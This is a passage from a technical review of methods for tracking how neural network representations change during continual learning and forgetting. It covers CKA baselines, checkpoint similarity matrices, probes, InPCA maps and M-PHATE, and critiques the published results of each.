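Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found similar results for networks that learn to balance a pole through trial and error. Each new task rotated or reflected the network's observations of the pole in a different way. They tested four algorithms on 50 seeds each. With all four, performance on an earlier task dropped sharply after at least one switch, even though training continued on all the tasks so far. For two of the algorithms, performance barely dipped along the straight line between checkpoints.

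Without replay or other protection, accuracy falls just as fast but recovers little. When De Lange and colleagues trained plain networks on Split MNIST, the largest fall in accuracy within ten steps averaged 86 points, and each task lasted about 500 steps. A similarity score computed at the end of such a task therefore also reflects changes from the hundreds of steps after most of the accuracy was lost. Forgetting can be especially quick in networks like these, which share an output layer across tasks, but much of the drift between two checkpoints may still be unrelated to forgetting.

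### What would have changed anyway

Representations also change when the task stays the same. Neuroscientists use the term "representational drift" only for changes in a task's representation that leave performance intact. In *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025), van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues argue that the same definition works for artificial networks. They distinguish drift from forgetting, in which performance falls, and recommend measuring drift over long periods and at as many times as possible.

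One source of drift is the random choice of training examples. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, analysed this drift in a linear network that had already reached its lowest loss. Many weight settings achieve that loss. Training corrects random changes that raise the loss, so the weights only fluctuate in those directions, but it doesn't correct changes that leave the loss the same, so the weights wander among these settings. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) finds that some features of this drift hold across several types of network and learning rule.

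In simple diffusion, the typical distance travelled grows with the square root of the number of steps, so 10,000 steps would move the weights about ten times as far as 100 steps. A fair baseline for a before-and-after comparison therefore has to involve the same amount of training.

1. Save the network when it finishes the old task, and make two copies.
2. Train one copy on the new task. Train the other on the old data for the same number of steps, with the same learning rate and batch size.
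3. Compute each copy's similarity to the saved network on the same inputs.
4. Repeat everything from several seeds, and compare the two scores within each seed.

The CKA of 0.22 in the two-task CIFAR-10 experiment would be strong evidence that the new task had an effect if the control scored 0.95, but much weaker evidence if the control scored 0.40.

The weights in this control may move much less than those of the copy learning the new task, because a network that has already fitted the old data gets only small gradients from them. Reporting how far the weights moved in each copy would show whether this happened. A second control trained on unseen images of the old classes, as in the experiment by Kamath and colleagues, would separate the effect of new data from that of a new task.

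The conclusion drawn from a similarity score can depend on the baseline. Yong and colleagues measured how similar unlearned and retrained networks were along one direction in activation space. For the unlearning method SSD, the similarity was close to the median for random directions, but unusually low compared with the similarity along directions in which retrained networks differ from one another.

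### Training history

Networks can also differ because they learned things in a different order, even after a long period of identical training. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small image classifiers from the same starting weights. One network in each pair learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order.

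Within 10,000 steps of this shared training, 16 of the 20 pairs met Mutlu's criterion for matching behaviour, which required both networks to reach at least 97% accuracy and to be within 0.2 points of each other. At that stage, their mean CKA over two layers was about 0.86, and they disagreed on 3.1% of the test images.

Five pairs continued training to 50,000 steps. Their accuracies then differed by only 0.18 points on average, but their mean CKA was about 0.81, slightly lower than at 10,000 steps. The pairs varied too much for Mutlu to conclude that their similarity was still falling. The difference in representations also persisted when the two early tasks used the same ten labels and differed only in whether the digits were upright or rotated.

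New linear probes distinguished the classes almost equally well in networks with either training history. With 500 labelled examples per class, the difference in probe accuracy averaged 0.09 points. With 50 per class, it was 0.58 points in favour of the networks that had learned 0 to 4 first, so probes on those networks may need slightly fewer examples.

In studies of forgetting, then, a CKA clearly below 1 between two networks can reflect their training histories rather than a difference in what they can do. Mutlu doesn't report pairs that had the same task order but received their early batches in a different random order. Without such pairs, it's hard to say how much of the gap comes from the task order and how much from any early difference that persists.

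### Similarity to a fixed reference

The simplest way to follow a representation is to keep the checkpoint from the end of the old task as a reference and compute the similarity of every later checkpoint to it. A steeper drop in similarity indicates faster change.

*On robustness of generative representations against catastrophic forgetting* (Masarczyk, Deja and Trzcinski, 2021) used such curves to compare classifiers with autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input. Both had the same architecture except for the output layer and learned five two-class tasks in order. CKA dropped abruptly in the classifiers when the next task began, but generally declined little or gradually in the autoencoders.

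The classifiers' similarity curves sometimes reversed direction. With pictures of clothing, the representation of the first task changed drastically during the second and third tasks, settled during the fourth, and became more similar to the reference again during the fifth. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have understated how much it had changed along the way.

Masarczyk and colleagues also fitted a linear classifier to the activations during each task and froze it afterwards. Its later accuracy didn't always follow the CKA curve. In variational autoencoders, which add randomness to the encoding, CKA changed considerably during the first two tasks on the two simpler datasets, yet the frozen classifiers stayed accurate. In ordinary autoencoders trained on CIFAR-10, CKA barely fell, but the frozen classifiers lost considerable accuracy. Because the classifiers were frozen,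 a drop in their accuracy could mean either that information had been lost or that it had moved.

A flat CKA curve doesn't prove that a representation has stopped changing. CKA is the cosine of an angle, so a constant score means only that the angle to the reference is constant. Geometrically, two checkpoints that each score 0.9 against the reference could score as low as 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62 against each other.

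Despite these problems, similarity to a reference can be a useful warning sign. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) further trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on satellite images or photographs of pets, then measured how much of its original accuracy on CIFAR-100 it had kept. The 48 runs covered four learning rates, three seeds and two training methods, full updates to the image encoder and LoRA, which makes only small, restricted updates.

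Ranking the runs by their CKA with the original model, computed on about 200 unlabelled images from the new task, gave almost the same order as ranking them by how much accuracy they kept. The rank correlation was 0.960 at the end of training and 0.959 after the first of six epochs. On two further datasets that Xia had set aside to test the finding, the correlation at the end of training was 0.952.

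This is good evidence that CKA can identify the riskier of several runs early, but weaker evidence about the cause, because higher learning rates generally increased both drift and forgetting. Within a single dataset and training method, the average correlation was lower, at 0.787. CKA scores also can't be converted directly into amounts of forgetting. After full training on traffic signs, CLIP had a CKA of 0.711 and kept 7.0% of its original CIFAR-100 accuracy. After full training on pets, its CKA was lower, at 0.676, but it kept 21.8%. Xia describes all the findings as correlational.

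### Comparing every checkpoint with every other

Measuring the similarity between every pair of checkpoints removes some of the ambiguity left by comparing each one with a single reference. Suppose three later checkpoints each have a CKA of 0.3 with the first. If their CKA with one another is 0.95, the representation changed once and then settled. If it is also 0.3, the representation kept changing.

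In a matrix of similarity scores between every pair of checkpoints, each row compares one checkpoint with all the others. The diagonal is always 1 because it compares each checkpoint with itself. A block of high scores around the diagonal marks a stable period, and a sharp edge between two blocks marks a quick transition. Scores that fall evenly with distance from the diagonal indicate steady drift. A patch of high scores far from the diagonal means that the representation has returned to something like an earlier state.

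Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, computed these matrices for image classifiers that trained on one dataset for up to 4,000 epochs, continuing long after they had fitted it. They describe three phases, in which the network first learns general patterns, then memorizes unusual or mislabelled images, and finally keeps changing while fitting the training data perfectly. The last phase is direct evidence that representations can change while training accuracy stays the same.

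The layers of vision transformers changed at about the same time, but those of ResNets changed at different times, so a pair of checkpoints could show one layer before a transition and another after it. Transitions were also sharper under ordinary stochastic gradient descent than under Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight.

Late in training, the first layer of the ResNets trained with Adam also resembled its random starting state more than it resembled itself at the epochs with the best early performance. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would not have shown the larger change between them.

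Sharon and Dar used training error to mark the start of the last phase, but they placed the boundary between the first two by hand, partly by looking at the CKA matrices. Some of the agreement between the phases and the blocks in the matrices therefore comes from how the phases were defined, so the matrices don't independently confirm all three.

Measuring at many checkpoints is most useful for studying forgetting when it pairs a similarity matrix with a matrix of accuracies. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (Si and Qin, 2026) does this for a ResNet that learned 20 tasks of five ImageNet classes each. At every checkpoint, the same held-out images from the first task were run through the network, and each image's activations were compared across checkpoints using cosine similarity. Unlike CKA, cosine similarity changes when units swap roles, which is appropriate for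 comparing successive checkpoints of one network.

With replay, the network kept its performance on old tasks while the first task's activations drifted steadily. The relations among images, measured with CKA, were much more stable than the activations. With a strong form of elastic weight consolidation, the activations hardly changed, but the network learned later tasks poorly, so the high similarity was a sign that it had nearly stopped learning.

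A second experiment used a recurrent network, which processes inputs over time, on 18 simple cognitive tasks. With replay, accuracy was at least 95% for almost every combination of task and checkpoint, but the correlation between the first and last checkpoints' activity over whole trials was only 0.59. How much a representation seems to have drifted depends on which aspect of it one compares, since the correlation was about 0.63 for each unit's average activity and about 0.43 for the timing of that activity.

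A matrix comparing every pair of checkpoints takes a lot of computation for long runs. With 100 checkpoints, each layer requires 4,950 comparisons. Sharon and Dar used only a subset of epochs to save computation and storage.

### Probe accuracy over time

Researchers can refit a linear probe at every checkpoint and plot its accuracy next to the old readout's. This helps show when old-task information becomes harder to read and when the old readout merely stops using it correctly.

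Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024) applied a similar test to the stability gap in *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*. At the end of each epoch, they classified images from the same activations both with the network's own linear head and by assigning each image to the class with the nearest average activation. They recomputed these averages from all the training data seen so far.

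They measured the gap as the largest fall during a new task, divided by accuracy before the task.

| Dataset and number of tasks | Linear head | Nearest class average |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | 54.0% | 13.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 63.0% | 22.8% |
| ImageNet-100, 5 tasks | 61.6% | 28.8% |
| ImageNet-100, 10 tasks | 49.2% | 12.1% |

The gap was two to four times larger with the linear head, so most of the temporary loss came from the readout. Some of the remaining loss may not come from the representation either, because each new task adds classes that an old image could be confused with. But Łapacz and colleagues tested only once per epoch, so they could have missed brief damage to the representation in the first few steps.

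Accuracy can also improve while a representation stays nearly the same. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers on geometry questions about 5,075 real cities, identified only by code numbers. The models never saw the coordinates, but a linear probe could recover them from the activations. In a model that learned to calculate angles between cities, the representation took shape in about the first 15% of training and then hardly changed, while the loss kept falling and accuracy kept rising. The probe's predictions also began to improve slightly before the model's accuracy did.

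Someone comparing two checkpoints from the last 85% of that run would have found almost no drift despite a real change in ability. This result is about initial learning, not forgetting, but a comparison could miss forgetting in the same way if later layers deteriorated while the representation stayed the same. Park also found that the arrangement of the cities varied considerably between seeds, even on the same task, and cautions that probes detect only the information researchers look for.

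### Maps built from predictions

A full matrix is hard to read when it covers thousands of checkpoints. Intensive principal component analysis (InPCA) turns a matrix of distances into a map on which each checkpoint is a point and each training run is a path. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) used InPCA to compare networks by their predictions.

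For each of *N* images, a checkpoint *u* assigns a probability *p*ᵤ(*c*) to every class *c*. The distance between checkpoints *u* and *v* is the Bhattacharyya distance, averaged over the images:

*d*(*u*, *v*) = −(1/*N*) Σ_images log Σ_*c* √(*p*ᵤ(*c*) *p*ᵥ(*c*)).

The distance is zero if the two checkpoints give the same probabilities for every image. If one checkpoint gives an image a 90% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being a dog, its distance is 0.07 from a checkpoint that gives 60% and 40%, and 0.51 from one that gives 10% and 90%.

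InPCA then centres the matrix of distances by subtracting its row and column averages and adding back the overall average, and multiplies the result by −½. The eigenvectors of this new matrix, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue's absolute value, give the coordinates. Some eigenvalues can be negative, and differences along the corresponding axes reduce the total distance, so two points can look far apart on the map even when the checkpoints make nearly the same predictions.

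Mao and colleagues mapped 151,407 checkpoints from 2,296 training configurations on CIFAR-10. The first three dimensions of the map captured 76% of the structure in the distances between checkpoints, and the first 50 captured 98%. Different architectures followed distinguishable paths, but the choice of optimizer made little difference. Larger networks followed much the same path as smaller ones of similar design, but faster.

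Because the networks learned at different speeds, Mao and colleagues compared them by progress rather than by number of steps. They measured each checkpoint's progress by finding the closest point on the shortest path from uniform guessing to perfectly correct answers. The same approach could help studies of forgetting compare methods that learn at different speeds.

The networks in the InPCA study didn't learn tasks in sequence, but InPCA could map forgetting if it used predictions for old-task images. New checkpoints can be added without recomputing the map, so a run on a new task and its control run could appear on the same map. A stability gap might appear as a detour, but a brief detour could lie mostly in dimensions that a three-dimensional plot leaves out.

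More importantly, the map uses only predictions, so two checkpoints with identical predictions occupy the same point, however different their hidden layers are. Mutlu's matched pairs would probably be close together on such a map despite their different representations. The map can show when old answers changed and whether they recovered, but not which layer was responsible. M-PHATE, the subject of the next section, maps hidden units instead.

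### Ambiguous curves, missed events and causes

Measuring an ambiguous score more often doesn't make it less ambiguous. In the earlier four-input example, unit 1 has activations 3*u* and unit 2 has activations *v*. Suppose the old task now depends on unit 1. In one invented run, unit 2 grows to 3, 6 and then 10 times its original strength, while unit 1 stays the same. In another, unit 1 shrinks from 3*u* to *u*, 0.5*u* and then 0.3*u*, while unit 2 stays the same.

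CKA with the starting point is 0.78, 0.35 and 0.20 in both runs. The full matrices are identical too, because at each checkpoint the runs' representations differ only in overall size, which does not affect CKA. In the first run, the feature that the old task needs keeps its strength. In the second, its strength falls to a tenth, and a little noise could make it unreadable. Telling the runs apart requires a measure sensitive to size, or a direct test of the feature.

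The spacing of checkpoints also limits what a curve can show. The largest losses often come just after a task switch, so it makes sense to measure most often then. Pusch and colleagues tested every 15 environment steps for the first 30,000 steps of each task and every 250 after that. Testing on fewer images reduces the computation needed for frequent measurement, but random error then makes the worst result look worse than it is. On Split MNIST, De Lange and colleagues found an average worst accuracy of 72.3% with the full test sets, 73.0% with 1,000 images per task and 69.4% with 100.

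Even measuring accuracy and similarity at many checkpoints doesn't prove that one change caused another. If a representation shifts just before accuracy falls, the shift may have caused the fall, or the same weight updates may have caused both at different speeds. Distinguishing these explanations requires intervening in training.

*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gradually increases the weight on new-task examples instead of switching to them all at once. This substantially reduced the temporary drop in old-task accuracy, so the abruptness of the switch contributes to the drop. The paper also takes the result as support for the view that smoothing preserves useful features, but the accuracy curve alone can't establish this. A steadier readout could produce the same improvement, and Łapacz and colleagues traced most of the stability gap to the readout.

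Si and Qin intervened on drift directly by adding a penalty, during replay, for moving the first task's activations away from their original values. A stronger penalty reduced drift and left accuracy on the first task about the same, but it lowered accuracy on newly introduced tasks. In that setting, drift was not causing the network to forget. Si and Qin caution that the penalty also changes the training problem in other ways, so the result doesn't prove that drift itself helps a network learn.

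Layer resets could similarly be used during training. Restoring the old head or the upper layers at the lowest point of a stability gap would test whether changes in those parts account for the temporary drop in performance. A reset at the end of training can only test the changes that remain.

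## Mapping hidden units across training with M-PHATE

Gigante and colleagues designed Multislice PHATE, or M-PHATE, to follow individual hidden units through training. CKA and InPCA cannot do this because CKA compares whole layers and InPCA compares predictions. Each point on an M-PHATE map is one unit at one checkpoint, so a unit's successive points show its path through training. Units that respond alike at the same checkpoint should appear close together.

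### How the map is made

M-PHATE needs a network with *m* hidden units, *n* checkpoints and a fixed sample of *p* inputs. The sample can be small. The example in the software documentation on PyPI's *M-PHATE* page uses ten test images of each digit, so *p* is 100. The calculation has six steps.

1. Run the sample through every checkpoint and record every unit's activation on every input.
2. Standardize each unit at each checkpoint by subtracting its mean over the *p* inputs and dividing by its standard deviation. The result, *T*(τ, *i*), is a list of *p* numbers that describes unit *i* at checkpoint τ.
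3. Link different units at the same checkpoint. The link from unit *i* to unit *j* has strength exp(−‖*T*(τ, *i*) − *T*(τ, *j*)‖^α / σ^α), where σ is the distance from unit *i* to its *k*th nearest neighbour at that checkpoint.
4. Link each unit to itself at other checkpoints, with strength exp(−‖*T*(τ, *i*) − *T*(υ, *i*)‖² / ε²). The constant ε is the distance from a unit to its κth nearest state at other checkpoints, averaged over all units and checkpoints.
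5. Set the links between different units at different checkpoints to zero. Put all the strengths in one matrix *K*, average it with its transpose because σ varies between units, and divide each row by its sum. The resulting matrix *P* gives the probabilities of a random walk over all units at all checkpoints.
6. Use PHATE to turn *P* into a map in two or three dimensions.

Standardization makes the distance between two units depend only on *r*, the correlation between their activations. Each standardized list has a squared length of *p*, so the squared distance between two lists is 2*p*(1 − *r*). Gigante and colleagues standardized the activations because most of the variation in the raw values came from constant offsets, and because the next layer can magnify any difference in activation with a larger weight.

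The M-PHATE experiments used *k* = 2, α = 5 and κ = 25. With α = 5, links weaken very quickly with distance. A unit at distance σ has a link of 0.37, but one at 1.5σ has a link of only 0.0005. In practice, each unit links to a few close neighbours.

Moon, van Dijk and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Structure and Transitions in High-Dimensional Biological Data*, introduced PHATE for data such as gene activity in single cells. It raises *P* to a power *t*, so that each row gives the probabilities of where a walker will be after *t* steps. The distance between two points *a* and *b* compares their rows:

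*D*(*a*, *b*) = ‖log *P*ᵗ(*a*) − log *P*ᵗ(*b*)‖.

A small *t* leaves the map noisy, and a large one merges separate paths. The software increases *t* until the von Neumann entropy of *P*ᵗ, which measures the variation left in it, stops falling steeply. Multidimensional scaling then places the points so that distances on the map match *D* as closely as possible.

With logarithms, a rise in probability from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as one from 0.1 to 0.2. Gigante and colleagues give the logarithmic formula but list γ = 0 as the setting for their experiments. According to the documentation of FlowJo, a cell-analysis program that includes PHATE, this setting replaces the logarithm with a square root. The second rise then counts about three times as much as the first, so the published maps probably depend less on small probabilities than they would with the logarithm.

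### Three units at two checkpoints

Suppose unit B resembles unit A at checkpoint 1 but unit C at checkpoint 2. The table gives invented link strengths, where A1 stands for unit A at checkpoint 1.

| | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
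| B2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |

The upper-left and lower-right blocks compare units at the same checkpoint. The other two blocks link each unit only to itself at the other checkpoint, so their off-diagonal entries are zero. B's link to itself is weak (0.2) because its responses have changed.

The second row sums to 2.1, so a walker at B1 stays there with probability 1/2.1, or 48%. It moves to A1 with probability 38%, to B2 with 10% and to C1 with 5%. It can't go straight to A2, but it can get there through A1 or B2. After two steps it is at A2 with probability 12.7% and at B2 with probability 9.1%.

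With *t* = 2, the logarithmic formula gives a distance of 1.7 between B1 and A2 and 3.3 between B1 and B2, so B's old state is closer to A's new state than to B's own new state. The square-root version gives the same order. On the map, B's path runs from A's neighbourhood to C's.

Unlike CKA, M-PHATE compares each unit with its own past, so it also registers when two units swap roles.

### Tests against other maps

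Gigante and colleagues first mapped a digit classifier with three layers of 64 units, which reached 96% validation accuracy after 300 epochs. The points were ordered by epoch, with large steps early in training and smaller ones as the network converged. In later epochs, units that responded most strongly to the same digit clustered, and units from different layers often overlapped.

"Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks" tests the map by counting how many of each point's ten nearest neighbours in the activations are also among its ten nearest on the map. It does this among all units at one epoch ("within") and among one unit's states at all epochs ("across"). It also computes the rank correlation between how fast the units move on the map and how fast the validation loss changes. The paper compares M-PHATE with diffusion maps, Isomap and t-SNE, running all four methods both with M-PHATE's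 links and with ordinary distances between points.

| Method | Links | Within | Across | Correlation with change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHATE | M-PHATE | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Diffusion maps | M-PHATE | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Isomap | M-PHATE | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| t-SNE | M-PHATE | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| PHATE | ordinary | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Diffusion maps | ordinary | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
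| Isomap | ordinary | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| t-SNE | ordinary | 0.06 | 0.96 | −0.04 |

Each unit has 191 others at the same epoch, so ten neighbours picked at random would give an overlap of about 0.05. Three of the four ordinary maps score no higher than that, or only slightly higher. M-PHATE's 0.26 is five times the chance level, but about three-quarters of a unit's nearest neighbours on the map are still not its nearest neighbours in the network. With 40 neighbours, M-PHATE scored 0.45 against a chance level of about 0.21. The map therefore shows a unit's path through training much more reliably than it shows which units are closest to it at a given epoch.

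Ordinary t-SNE did slightly better than M-PHATE across epochs. In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, Gigante and colleagues explain that t-SNE does this by grouping each unit's own points together, which loses nearly all the relations between units. They ran t-SNE with default settings, so tuning might have improved its results.

One reviewer of Gigante and colleagues' paper also found the maps' smooth paths unsurprising, because the only links across time connect a unit to itself. Smoothness alone is weak evidence about learning. The software's documentation demonstrates the method on 50 points that move at random for 100 steps. A similar simulation would be a useful control, because learning isn't needed to explain any pattern that also appears there.

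### The forgetting experiment

The forgetting experiment used Split MNIST in all three learning scenarios. The network had two hidden layers of 400 units and trained for four epochs on each task. Gigante and colleagues recorded activations every 50 batches, which gave 16 snapshots per task.

They compared three training schemes. One used the Adagrad optimizer and another used Adam, both with no protection for old tasks. The third, a simple form of replay called naive rehearsal, also used Adam but filled half of each batch with stored examples from earlier tasks.

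Gigante and colleagues report that the arrangement of units tended to survive each change of task in the networks that forgot least. In networks trained with Adam alone, the links between units changed rapidly at the switch, which they call structural collapse. Validation loss also changed rapidly at the switch and eventually rose. Units' paths crossed more often in networks with higher loss. Gigante and colleagues interpret a crossing as a sign that a unit has taken on a new function and no longer performs the one it had for earlier tasks.

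In their NeurIPS reply, they suggest that the first gradients of a new task are so large that Adam builds up momentum (a running average of past gradients) and pushes all the units the same way. They didn't test this. Naive rehearsal also used Adam but kept much more of its structure in the class-incremental scenario, so the optimizer can't be the whole explanation. Clearing the momentum at every task switch would test the idea directly.

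It is unclear from the maps which layer matters more for forgetting. According to the paper's supplement, the second layer's structure collapsed less than the first's, and most of its change came within two or three snapshots of a task switch, while the first layer kept changing throughout each task. In the reply to the reviewers, however, the significant changes at a switch are said to occur in the second layer, while the first evolves more smoothly. The two accounts may refer to different aspects of the maps, but they suggest different layers as the likely site of forgetting. Resetting one layer at a time, as Ramasesh and colleagues did, could settle the question.

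A snapshot every 50 batches is also coarse for this purpose. Much of the forgetting may happen before the first snapshot after a task switch, given how quickly De Lange and colleagues' plain networks lost accuracy on Split MNIST.

### Cluster agreement and final loss

To measure structural collapse, Gigante and colleagues clustered the units by their positions on the map, once before each switch and once after it. They compared the two clusterings with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often they agree on whether a pair of units belongs together, corrected for chance agreement. Identical clusterings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

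They averaged the index over four switches, six choices for the number of clusters and 20 random seeds. The table shows these averages next to the final validation loss on all five tasks.

| Scenario | Scheme | Final loss | Cluster agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Rehearsal | 0.047 | 0.741 |
| Task-incremental | Adagrad | 0.104 | 0.772 |
| Task-incremental | Adam | 0.042 | 0.716 |
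| Domain-incremental | Rehearsal | 0.709 | 0.719 |
| Domain-incremental | Adagrad | 0.462 | 0.768 |
| Domain-incremental | Adam | 1.062 | 0.740 |
| Class-incremental | Rehearsal | 2.904 | 0.614 |
| Class-incremental | Adagrad | 1.884 | 0.632 |
| Class-incremental | Adam | 4.156 | 0.466 |

Gigante and colleagues report a strong negative correlation between agreement and loss, but print it as 0.94, without the minus sign. The linear correlation recomputed from the nine rows is similar, at −0.95, but it depends on the three class-incremental rows, which have the highest losses and the lowest agreement. The rank correlation over all nine rows is weaker, at −0.68. Among the six rows that aren't class-incremental, the rank correlation is +0.09 and the linear correlation is −0.12, so agreement is almost no help in predicting loss there.

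The relationship between agreement and loss within each scenario differs too. In the class-incremental rows, loss falls as agreement rises, whereas in the task-incremental rows it rises with agreement, and Adam has the lowest of both. Three rows per scenario are far too few to establish a trend, but they don't support a general rule.

Losses from different scenarios also aren't on the same scale. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a network that gives every answer equal probability has a loss of 0.69 when there are two possible answers and 2.30 when there are ten, so part of the correlation may just reflect the number of classes. The published version of Gigante and colleagues' paper adds a repeat of the experiment on CIFAR-10, with a correlation of 0.86, but pooling the scenarios could cause the same problem. A fairer test would use the 20 seeds separately and check whether, within one scenario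 and one training scheme, networks with less agreement end up with higher loss.

The table also conflicts with the paper's description of Adam as the worst performer. Adam had the highest loss in two scenarios but the lowest in the task-incremental one. A reviewer raised this point about Adam before publication. Rehearsal, ranked first overall in the text, never had the lowest loss. That ranking may be based on accuracy, and lower loss doesn't always mean higher accuracy.

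Comparing Adam with and without rehearsal is more informative than comparing Adam with Adagrad, which ran with ten times the learning rate. In the class-incremental scenario, rehearsal reduced the loss from 4.156 to 2.904 and increased agreement from 0.466 to 0.614. In the domain-incremental scenario, it reduced the loss from 1.062 to 0.709 but slightly lowered agreement, so rehearsal can protect old tasks without preserving the clusters.

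There is reason to expect such exceptions. If all the units in one cluster swapped roles with all those in another, the sorting would be unchanged, so agreement would be 1, but the old readout would fail. If units moved between clusters and the readout changed with them, agreement would fall without any forgetting.

A separate experiment on generalization gives a more consistent result. Gigante and colleagues trained eight networks that memorized their training images to different degrees, and measured how widely the units spread out on each map. The networks with the largest gap between training and validation loss had the least spread, with a rank correlation of −0.98. The correlation was still −0.95 when they built the maps from training images alone. This is evidence that the maps reflect performance, but none of these networks learned a second task.

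### Recurrent networks

Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues (2024), in *Multiway Multislice PHATE*, extended M-PHATE to recurrent networks, which update the same hidden units at every time-step of a sequence. Each point on their MM-PHATE map is one unit at one time-step of one epoch. The map links each unit to other units at the same time-step and epoch, and to itself at all other time-steps and epochs.

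The main example is a network with 20 units that learned to use recordings of a monkey's brain cells to tell which of eight directions the monkey was reaching in, with a validation accuracy of 74%. The M-PHATE map showed a clear reorganization between about epochs 40 and 90, mainly at later time-steps, roughly while validation accuracy rose and levelled off. Maps made with five standard methods, including t-SNE and principal component analysis, did not show this reorganization clearly.

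MM-PHATE also preserved neighbourhoods better than the other methods. Among units at the same time-step, 62% of the five nearest neighbours were correct, compared with 44% for t-SNE, the next best method. Chance would give about 26%, and three of the standard methods scored 29%.

Xie and colleagues then checked the map against measurements that didn't use it. They fitted linear probes at every time-step, masked parts of the input sequence, and estimated how much information the hidden states carried about the correct answer. From epoch 30 to 50, early and late time-steps began to differ in probe accuracy, as they did in the spread of their units on the map. Late in training, the units at early time-steps kept spreading out on the map, but neither probe accuracy nor the estimated information increased. The network was overfitting, and the extra spread was unrelated to the task, though someone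 looking only at the map might have mistaken it for learning.

They also divided the 20 units into two groups by how well each unit kept distinguishing between time-steps, and built a smaller network from each group. The network built from the more discriminating units was much more accurate. This comes closer to a causal test than anything in the original M-PHATE study, because it measures what the units in a cluster can do.

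In a second example, a 30-unit network learned to recognize activities such as walking and sitting from smartphone sensors. Around epoch 7, its states began to move across the map in the opposite direction during a sequence, just as accuracy rose sharply.

Neither example involves forgetting, because each network learned a single task. Xie and colleagues warn that the map may be harder to interpret when training is not smooth, for instance after an abrupt restart. A sudden change of task could well cause the same difficulty.

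### What the maps leave out

The matrix *K* has one row for every unit at every checkpoint. The Split MNIST experiment had 800 hidden units and 80 checkpoints, so *K* had 64,000 rows and about 4.1 billion entries. Under 2% of the entries can be nonzero, which reduces the computation, and PHATE reduces it further by calculating the map for 3,000 representative points and placing the rest around them. Gigante and colleagues still expected the method to be slow on larger networks. They also said that convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, would need a new way of comparing units across layers.

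*K* has no direct links between different units at different checkpoints, which matters when one unit starts responding to what another used to respond to. If unit A stops responding to cats and unit D starts, the old A and the new D will be close on the map only if the walk can reach both through other points. Linking every pair that responds alike would give back ordinary PHATE, which did badly in the tests, but nobody seems to have tried the many ways of linking only some of those pairs.

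Reducing thousands of points to two dimensions also distorts the distances between them. Moon and colleagues accept this for pictures, as long as separate paths look separate, but keep more dimensions when they cluster points. Gigante and colleagues measured cluster agreement on the picture itself. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) avoids this problem by using PHATE and similar methods only for illustration and computing every measurement from the original activations. The shapes in a map can also mislead. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) describes a spiral in t-SNE maps of language models' training and concludes that it comes mainly from the mapping method.

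The maps also do not show whether a collapse at a task switch causes forgetting. One could test this by training with a penalty that holds the clusters in place and checking whether the network still forgets, as Si and Qin did for drift.

Standardization may be the most serious limitation for studies of forgetting, because it removes changes in the size of a unit's activations, which can matter to an old task. In the two invented runs from the previous section, a unit grew or shrank tenfold, but the standardized activations are the same at every checkpoint, so no point on the map would move. In a test on simulated units with known behaviour, Xie and colleagues found it helpful that MM-PHATE reduced the effect of growth in activation size, which dominated the other maps.

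A unit that stops responding has a standard deviation of zero, which makes the formula in step 2 undefined. Step 2 already computes each unit's standard deviation, and plotting it over time next to the map would reveal both kinds of change.

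## How a single feature is lost: overlap, fading and misreading

M-PHATE follows hidden units but discards changes in how strongly they respond. Masip and colleagues instead track the direction and strength of features. In their framework, later training can damage a feature in three ways. Another feature can come to share its direction, its own signal can weaken, or the readout can stop matching it. CKA combines the first two effects into one number and leaves out the readout.

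### Features as directions

The framework assumes that a layer encodes each feature as a direction in its activation space, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. If a layer encodes *n* features, its activations for an input *x* are

*a*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*)φ₁ + *f*₂(*x*)φ₂ + … + *f*ₙ(*x*)φₙ.

The number *f*ᵢ(*x*) measures how strongly feature *i* is present in the input. For a photograph of a cat, it might be high for fur and zero for wheels. The feature vector φᵢ has one entry for each unit in the layer. Its direction shows where the layer encodes the feature, and its length shows how strongly the layer encodes it.

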